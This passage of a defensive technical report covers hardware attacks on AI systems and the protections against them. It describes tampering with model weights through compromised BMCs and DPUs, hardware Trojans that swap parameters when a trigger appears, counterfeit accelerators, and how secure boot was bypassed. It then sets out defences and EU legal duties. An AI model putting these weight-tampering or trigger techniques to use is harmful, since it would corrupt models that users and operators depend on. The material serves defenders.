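The probability of "yes" is now 66 per cent. At 16 bits per weight, the attacker has rewritten 8 KB of a model that may occupy many gigabytes. The change would have much less effect on questions that produce very different internal values, so ordinary accuracy tests could miss it. Eclypsium may have used another method. Neither 何 nor Kalaycı (2026, *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*) names the model or gives its estimates before and after the attack.

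According to Kalaycı, the attacker must control the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The "less than a minute" presumably excludes the time needed to gain this control, which could be far longer.

NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this route. The IOMMU and confidential computing, for example, can both keep a DPU out of memory it doesn't need. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how customers configure and use them. The two positions are compatible, and the demonstration is best read as evidence of what an attacker could do on a poorly configured server. The GPUThor paper reports that the IOMMU is often off on Ubuntu, so such servers are not rare.

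Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells firmware security, and its product page *AI Infrastructure* advertises checks for this equipment. It also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). But two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible.

*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target, so many attackers wouldn't need to tamper with firmware. Firmware is more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden or regain access after the owner has reinstalled everything. Geller also quotes an example that would be less visible than bad medical advice, in which a model that writes software could be biased towards weakening certificate checks or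 choosing unsafe components.

### How attackers could get that far

BMCs have a poor security record. In 2025 NVIDIA's security team examined BMC firmware used in data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. In June of that year the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw discovered by Eclypsium, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw lets attackers bypass the login in AMI's widely used BMC software.

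After Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, fixed an earlier flaw, the security company Binarly examined the rest of the code and found two more, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* quotes Binarly as calling them "even worse". Binarly then announced another pair, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. SpaceDaily's *Binarly Unveils Broken Trust Research* describes how these let attackers install malicious firmware that is hard to remove.

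Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious code from the BMC, because the BMC's firmware is stored on a separate memory chip. This is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole servers. In 2019 Eclypsium described an attack called Cloudborne, in which one customer leaves malicious code in the BMC that remains when the next customer takes over the machine.

In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen further BMC flaws in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that runZero's scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Owners should keep BMCs on a separate management network, so these are vulnerable partly because of how their owners set them up. The count doesn't show how many are in AI servers.

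DPUs are newer and have had less scrutiny. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and installed malicious start-up code, which they call the first known DPU bootkit. They then used the DPU to attack the host's memory by DMA. Both work at Eclypsium, so the October demonstration may have built on this research, though the company hasn't confirmed it in the accounts above.

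CVE-2026-65094, a flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in July 2026, may offer another way to gain the foothold that Eclypsium's attack assumes. According to Cyber Security News, a user of a virtual machine can exploit the flaw to write to unintended locations in memory, which may let them run code on the affected system. If that code could control the DPU, a cloud customer could gain the foothold, though nobody has publicly shown the two attacks combined.

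According to NVIDIA's *DPU Mode Installation*, a new BlueField DPU is configured by default to trust its host, and the owner has to disable a management connection from the host to protect the DPU. If the owner skips that step, an intruder on the host has a route into the DPU, where malicious code could survive a clean-up of the host.

ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 small start-up programs, signed by Microsoft, that contained decade-old vulnerabilities. As with Qualcomm's old Hexagon libraries, the signatures were still valid, so attackers could use the programs to bypass secure boot.

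The other case involved the UEFI Shell, a diagnostic tool that can modify physical memory. Some firmware is supposed to remove the tool from the list of start-up options when secure boot is on. BugsToday's *Secure Boot Can Be Bypassed From UEFI Shell* (2026) explains that the firmware didn't always remove duplicate entries, so an attacker with enough local or physical access could add one and start the tool anyway. The flaw affected AMI and Insyde firmware, as well as Cisco's UCS servers.

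### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone secretly adds to a chip during design or manufacture. Its trigger detects a particular signal and activates its payload, which leaks data or changes a result. Chip companies license circuit blocks from other firms, use outside design software and often send the finished design to a separate factory, so someone could add a Trojan at many points.

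In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a hardware Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. The Trojan detects when the accelerator is processing one particular traffic-sign model and replaces 30 of the model's parameters, or 0.069 per cent, with the attacker's values. The altered model misreads signs that carry a visual mark chosen by the attacker. The Trojan added 0.24 per cent to the accelerator's circuitry and did not slow it down.

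The replacement happens inside the accelerator, so the model file and the copy in main memory stay correct. A checksum of either would pass, and so would a check of the integrity tags on encrypted memory. But the attack depends on a particular model. If the owner retrains the model, the Trojan may no longer detect it, and the replacement values may no longer produce the intended mistake. The attacker would then need a way to send the Trojan new values.

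In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Clements and Lao altered the neurons' calculations instead of the weights. They made a network that reads handwritten digits give a chosen answer for a chosen image by modifying an average of only 0.03 per cent of the neurons in one layer. The changes did not show up in its results on the ordinary test images.

Trojans can be smaller still. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues added a tiny capacitor to an ordinary processor and had the chip manufactured. The capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. A program can fill the capacitor by making the wire switch very often, and the circuit then changes the bit that controls the program's privileges. In normal use, the charge leaks away before the capacitor fills.

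Triggers based on data are simpler, but the attacker has to choose their length carefully. Suppose a Trojan in an accelerator checks a billion values a second for one 16-bit pattern. On random data, it would fire about 15,000 times a second and the maker would soon notice. With a 64-bit pattern, it would fire by chance once in about 585 years:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds

Random testing is very unlikely to find such a trigger. Across a million chips, the trigger would still fire about every five hours, but each time it might spoil only one answer among billions. These figures are rough because real data isn't random. Attackers can also deliver triggers to an accelerator easily, because anyone who can submit a picture or a prompt can influence the numbers that pass through the chip.

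No commercial AI chip is publicly known to contain a hardware Trojan. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on Supermicro server boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has presented one of the chips as evidence. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors, and the regulators published no technical evidence.

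This absence is only weak evidence that Trojans don't exist, since few laboratories can look for them. Attackers have easier options, which is a better reason to worry less about Trojans. A Trojan requires access to a design or factory, often years before the chip is in use, and its creator can't correct mistakes. The BMC flaws allow comparable damage to servers already running. A state that wanted to compromise every copy of a rival's accelerator might still consider a Trojan worth the trouble.

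### Fake and altered accelerators

Counterfeiters usually want money rather than access. They often rewrote the firmware of old, cheap graphics cards so that the cards identified themselves as newer models. By 2018 these fakes were familiar enough that GPU-Z, a popular program for identifying graphics cards, added a warning for them. The fakes typically used old chips because newer NVIDIA cards reject firmware without a valid signature.

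Evidence about data-centre accelerators is thinner. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips among the reasons AI security has to extend below the software. Eclypsium, a vendor, claims on its product page that some AI hardware arrives with tampered or counterfeit components, but it cites no cases that would show how often this happens.

Genuine chips can be altered too. NVIDIA sold the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, with most of its features disabled. In *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) reports unlocking the card's full computing performance and all 64 GB of its usable high-bandwidth memory. The talk's title compares the result to an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU. A dishonest seller could try to pass off an unlocked card as the more expensive A100. The card would work, but someone other than NVIDIA would have removed its limits and possibly made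 other changes.

Simple tests catch crude fakes. A buyer can measure a card's speed and fill its whole memory with different values, then read them back. An 8 GB card sold as a 24 GB one will lose or overwrite most of the data. These tests can't show whether someone has tampered with an otherwise genuine card.

### Checking a chip and its firmware

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
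|---|---|---|
| Firmware signature | Code that the maker did not approve | Flaws in approved code, or old versions that remain valid |
| Device certificate | A fake chip without the maker's secret key | A Trojan in a genuine chip, or changes elsewhere on the board |
| Design verification | Circuits that break a stated rule | Rules that nobody thought to state, and changes at the factory |
| Imaging of finished chips | Differences between the chip and its design | Very small changes, and Trojans already in the design |

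BlueField cards use secure boot to check firmware signatures. As on edge devices, the boot chain NVIDIA documents starts with permanent code in the chip. Lyakhov and Michael's bypass shows that a sound first step doesn't guarantee that later steps are secure.

Google adds an independent chip, Titan, to its servers. According to ACM Queue, Titan sits between the main processor and the memory that holds the start-up firmware. It keeps the machine in reset while it verifies its own firmware and then the server's, so the processor doesn't run any unchecked start-up code. This would catch firmware that a compromised BMC had rewritten, but not changes made to the weights after start-up.

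Device certificates, the basis of GPU attestation, address counterfeits more directly. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI*, their authority comes from the maker, which endorses each device's identity before shipping it. A relabelled older GPU could not pass as an H100 without a stolen key. Certificates would not expose a hardware Trojan, though, because the factory certifies every chip it makes, including sabotaged ones.

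Test inputs alone are not enough to find a Trojan before manufacture. Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit obeys a rule for every possible input. One useful rule for an accelerator is that each weight reaching a multiplier must equal the weight read from memory. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan breaks this rule, so a successful proof would show that it is absent, however rare its trigger. Proving such rules for an entire modern accelerator is very difficult, so engineers usually verify smaller blocks. They also compare successive versions of the design, which can reveal a circuit added by a later contractor but not one present from the start.

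A factory could still add a circuit after all these checks. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues tested whether microscopes could find such changes. One group made small changes to the designs of four chips, and another compared electron-microscope images of the manufactured chips with either the altered or the original designs. The second group found 37 of 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made on a 28-nanometre process. Current AI accelerators use processes of around 4 nanometres, which makes the same comparison much harder. The imaging also destroys the chip, so a customer can inspect only a sample and must assume the rest match.

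## Defences available in December 2026

Many published defences need a new chip, or software changes that only a phone or GPU maker can make. For someone protecting a device today, a defence is practical if it ships in products, the owner or maker can switch it on, and its overhead is known. The table applies these criteria to four common deployments.

| Deployment | Settings | Cost | Attacker they stop | What remains |
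|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop NPU | Current driver and firmware, no direct driver access for apps, IOMMU on | Restarts for updates; the IOMMU slows some NPUs by up to 15 to 20% | A malicious app that uses a known flaw | New flaws, devices out of support, an owner who copies the model from memory |
| Embedded board sold to customers (Jetson Orin or Thor) | Secure boot, disk encryption, memory encryption | Irreversible factory steps; little or no slowdown from memory encryption, according to NVIDIA | A thief who removes the disk, unsigned software, a probe that reads the memory wires | Flaws in signed software, an intruder with administrator rights, a well-equipped laboratory |
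| Workstation GPU | ECC and IOMMU together, error monitoring, trusted programs only | On the A6000, 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed for ECC | A program that relies on single-bit flips, and most known routes from the GPU to the host | Crashes on demand, rare silent corruption |
| Shared server accelerator | One customer per GPU, ECC, IOMMU, confidential mode | Idle capacity; confidential mode costs 1 to 3% of speed if well configured and up to about 48% if not | Other customers, an intruder on the host | Anyone who can attach a device to the server's memory, flaws in the processor's protection |

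The IOMMU barely qualifies for the GPU rows because NVIDIA's advice includes no figure for the slowdown it causes on GPUs. An owner can measure the slowdown by running the usual workload with the IOMMU on and then off.

### Phones and laptops

The owner of a phone or laptop can do little to secure its NPU except install updates. Intel laptops running Windows need driver version 32.0.100.4511 or later, and their owners should keep checking for a fix to the flaws listed in August.

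How long a phone receives updates matters as much as the speed of any single fix. Google promises seven years of updates for Pixel phones from the Pixel 8 onwards, but many cheaper phones get far fewer. A company with a valuable model in an app can withhold the model from phones that no longer receive security updates, though it would lose some customers.

An update can also remove a defence. *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reports that a firmware update had quietly removed memory encryption from some of AMD's consumer processors. After complaints, AMD promised to restore it in July. *MSI Brings Optimized "CXMT" DDR5 Memory Support* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the motherboard maker MSI released firmware that month that enabled it again. These are desktop processors, but it makes sense to recheck the security settings on any machine after a firmware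 update.

### What a Jetson board does by default

Secure boot is off on a new Jetson board. To turn it on, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the company building the product has to generate a pair of signing keys, prepare the encryption keys, write a configuration file, burn the fuses and load the board with signed software. Once the company sets the fuse for security mode, the chip blocks nearly all further changes, so it is worth rehearsing the whole process on a few spare boards.

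Burning the fuses protects the start-up chain only as far as the bootloader. The bootloader then checks the operating system with a different set of keys, and the maker has to enable this second stage, called UEFI Secure Boot, separately. If the maker only burns the fuses, the board verifies its bootloader and then starts any operating system it finds.

A leaked signing key would let an attacker sign malicious start-up software. Jetson Thor, the newest series, accepts 16 signing keys, and the maker can revoke 15 of them. A company that loses control of one key can therefore move to another without recalling its products.

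Disk encryption is off by default too. According to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption*, the maker has to turn it on by setting ROOTFS_ENC=1 when loading the board's software. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* explains that each board then gets its own passphrase, and Linux encrypts and decrypts data blocks as they move between the disk and the file system. The slowdown matters little in a device that runs one model, because the program normally loads the weights from disk into memory only when it starts.

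NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* states that memory encryption is on by default on Jetson Orin, starting with a January 2023 software release, and that it should not affect memory performance. NVIDIA says it is also on by default on Thor. The bootloader reports whether encryption is on, so a maker can check every unit on the production line. Encryption protects the weights from a probe on the memory wires, but not from a program with administrator rights. A maker worried about altered or replayed data should ask NVIDIA whether the chip detects either.

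All of these protections depend on the software that NVIDIA signs. Kaiser's bypass of secure boot, published in September 2026, worked on boards with all of them in place. NVIDIA's newest release is JetPack 7.2.2, which contains Jetson Linux 39.2.2. Before shipping a product, a maker should compare its exact module and software branch with the fixed versions in Kaiser's advisory, since two Thor modules had no fix when the advisory came out.

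### Did AMD slow down DDR5 memory?

Bit flips in main memory can corrupt any model that a processor or NPU runs from it. A report circulated in October 2026 that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to guard against Rowhammer, but it is about half right.

Phoenix, an attack from ETH Zürich and Google, flipped bits on all 15 SK hynix DDR5 modules tested and gained higher privileges on an ordinary Ryzen desktop in 109 seconds, according to Antipov (2026) in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. In response, AMD gave motherboard makers firmware with a different way of scheduling memory refreshes, called Mixed Refresh Mode. New firmware for a number of desktop boards makes this mode the default.

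The change predates October, however. SecurityWeek reported in September 2025, when Phoenix became public, that AMD had released updates for client machines the week before. Mujtaba's *ASUS Intros New BIOS For Its AM5 800 & 600-Series Motherboards* describes what appears to be the same change of default in earlier ASUS firmware.

No one has shown how much slower the memory became, either. The only precise figure in Antipov's account is 8.4 per cent, which the Phoenix researchers measured when they tripled the refresh rate. Antipov points out that this figure doesn't apply to AMD, which uses a different mechanism. According to the ASUS guidance that Mujtaba reproduces, the old mode is generally better for games and the new one is sometimes slightly better for raw bandwidth, but the differences are "typically marginal".

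The known drawback is instability on computers whose owners had tuned the memory by hand. The new mode enforces some timing values that the old one ignored, and overly tight values can cause crashes. Going back to the old mode restores the previous behaviour but removes the protection. An owner who runs other people's code should keep the new default and loosen the memory timings instead. The choice matters less for a home computer, since no Rowhammer attack has been confirmed in a real incident.

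AMD also recommends processors whose memory controllers support refresh management, including its fourth-generation server chips and several series of laptop chips. However, Hu and colleagues point out that a DDR5 processor may support refresh management without using it.

### Workstation GPUs

NVIDIA updated its Rowhammer advice in August 2026, after GPUThor defeated the ECC it had recommended a year earlier. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarises the new advice for its members. NVIDIA advises owners to turn on ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

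ECC takes 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB of memory, and the owner can turn it on with one command and a restart. The July 2025 version of the advice also covered Jetson modules and most recent NVIDIA generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs whose memory has its own error correction use it automatically. AMD also cited ECC as protection for its GDDR6 graphics cards in its December 2025 response to Lin and colleagues, but that response predates GPUThor. The published attacks on GPU memory have all targeted NVIDIA cards, so nobody knows how well AMD's ECC would resist them.

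The IOMMU is the setting most likely to be misconfigured. Schneier notes that it is disabled by default in the BIOS. OSG tells administrators to verify that it is both enabled and enforcing isolation, because a device can bypass an IOMMU that is turned on.

NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. The GPUThor results support the claim that it limits the route, but not that it blocks it. Lin and colleagues found 27 usable errors with ECC on. Turning on the IOMMU would have left the attacker only one of them, which is still enough for an attacker with time to search.

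Any user of the machine can read the corrected-error counter, so an attacker can use it to find weak memory cells even though ECC hides the bit flips. Monitoring the counter could catch this search. An administrator should record the count at short intervals and investigate a rise early, because the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

The simplest precaution is to run only trusted code on the GPU. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that even a GPU with one user is vulnerable if it runs untrusted code, such as a package that a training script downloads. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, so attackers may no longer need the skill to develop the attack themselves.

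### Shared servers

The Next Web reports that the researchers advise cloud companies not to share a physical GPU between customers who don't trust each other. That can be expensive. If three customers each need a GPU for 30 per cent of the day, one shared card can serve them all, but separating them takes three cards that sit idle most of the time. Customers with steady, heavy workloads lose much less, because they would fill a whole GPU anyway. A provider can also let customers take turns by the day instead of by the millisecond, and reset the GPU between turns.

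Giving each customer a whole GPU stops one customer from flipping bits in another's model or reading what that model left in local memory. It doesn't protect the host from a customer who takes over the GPU, so the server still needs ECC and the IOMMU.

NVIDIA's preference for data-centre products rests on limited evidence, since researchers have tested few of them. The Next Web leaves open whether the takeover would work on an A100. The GPUThor paper claims that triple flips would get past the A100's error correction, but nobody has yet produced a flip on an A100. Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures, which would slow but not prevent an attack that depends on detected errors.

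Confidential mode is worth turning on when the customer has to worry about attacks from the host's software. The customer has to check both attestation reports and, before paying for the mode, should test whether it slows the serving software. The mode protects poorly against a provider that might itself be the attacker, as attacks using cheap devices on the memory bus showed.

### What is still research

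Owners cannot switch on several strong defences, including the memory-protection designs MGX and SeDA, sNPU's marks on scratchpad lines, TZ-LLM's protected path to the NPU, per-row activation counting on GPUs, and masking.

Runtime monitoring is simple, but it is further from use than one might expect. Counters added to the accelerator record events as a model runs, such as memory reads or skipped multiplications. A detector learns the usual counts and raises an alarm when a run looks different. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, recommend such counters for edge devices because they only observe the chip and add little overhead.

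SAMURAI, a 2025 design for counters of this kind with a small detector on the same chip, reached up to 97 per cent accuracy at recognising inputs crafted to fool a model. That sounds high, but a camera analyses a great many pictures. If the detector wrongly flagged 3 per cent of normal frames, a camera processing ten frames a second would raise about 26,000 false alarms a day:

10 × 86,400 × 0.03 = 25,920

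The maker could wait for several suspicious frames in a row, which would cut the false alarms but let a brief attack through.

The result also provides little evidence about flipped weights. In an ordinary network, the chip does the same number of multiplications and reads the same number of bytes whatever the weights are, so many counters would not change after an attack. Only counters that depend on the values, such as a count of the zeros a layer produces, might detect the attack. Because the counters are circuits, adding them requires a new chip.

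### What EU law requires

Until recently, a maker could leave all of these settings off without breaking any general law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act changes this for most products that connect to a network or another device. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send fuller details within 72 hours and report again within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The rule covers products already on sale. Had it applied in 2021, Samsung would have had to report the attacks on its NPU driver within 24 hours of learning of them.

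The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must then assess the risks of each product, ship it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and protect the confidentiality and integrity of its data. They must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, and tell buyers when support will end. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

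The Act doesn't prescribe particular technologies, and the right choice depends on the maker's risk assessment. But a company that sells a networked camera with secure boot and disk encryption turned off would have to explain why if the board supports both. The date applies to each unit, not to the design, so a camera designed in 2026 has to comply if the maker is still putting new units on the market in 2028. Cars and medical devices are outside the Act because other EU rules cover them.

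### A worked case: a camera in a shop

Suppose a company sells a camera that counts customers and notices empty shelves. It runs a proprietary image model with 3 million weights on a Jetson Orin Nano module. The camera hangs within reach of the public, connects to the shop's network and runs no software except the company's own. The likely threats, roughly from the least effort to the most, are these:

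- A thief removes the drive and copies the model and any stored video.
- An intruder on the shop's network takes control of the running camera.
- Someone loads altered software, to spy on customers or make the camera miscount.
- A competitor buys a camera and works on it in a laboratory.

Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen drive. It is especially important on the Orin Nano, because NVIDIA's instructions put the encrypted system on an external storage device, which a thief can unplug. The company should also delete video as soon as the camera has counted the people in it, to leave less footage for an attacker to steal.

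Secure boot blocks the altered software if the company both burns the fuses and enables UEFI Secure Boot. The company should keep the signing key offline, because anyone who stole it could sign software for every camera. An Orin board costs less than a Thor, but before choosing either, the company should find out how it could respond to a leaked key.

None of the hardware settings stops the intruder on the network. Anyone with administrator access to a running camera sees the disk unlocked and the memory decrypted, and can copy the weights much as Naskar did on a Jetson Xavier. The company has to prevent the break-in with ordinary measures: no shared default password, no open services that the camera doesn't need, and automatic updates. It should put more effort into these measures than into any exotic hardware defence. Rowhammer is a minor concern because an attacker who can run programs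 on this camera probably has easier ways to do harm.

Defences against an attacker who has the device in a laboratory are harder to judge. Memory encryption, which is already on, defeats a probe that only reads the memory wires. Extracting the weights from the chip's radio emissions looks uneconomic. Horvath and colleagues needed five or six minutes per weight, so 3 million weights would occupy one graphics card for about 30 years, and they demonstrated the attack only on early layers. Protection against voltage glitching is less certain. NVIDIA says its chips since the Tegra X2 contain countermeasures, but its statement is not an independent test. A competitor would probably look first for another mistake in the signed start-up software, like the one Kaiser found.

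The company should therefore turn on all four protections (the fuses, UEFI Secure Boot, disk encryption and memory encryption) and assume that a determined competitor will still get the model eventually. It can reduce the damage by releasing an improved model every year and by adding a watermark that would help it prove a theft in court. Moving the model to a server would protect it better, but the shop would have to send its video out of the building. That would create a privacy risk, and the camera would stop working whenever the connection failed.

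If the company puts a camera on the EU market in January 2028 and shops can be expected to use it for five years, it must provide security updates until at least January 2033. Many of those fixes will have to come from NVIDIA, so the company should get a written end date for the module's software support before choosing it.
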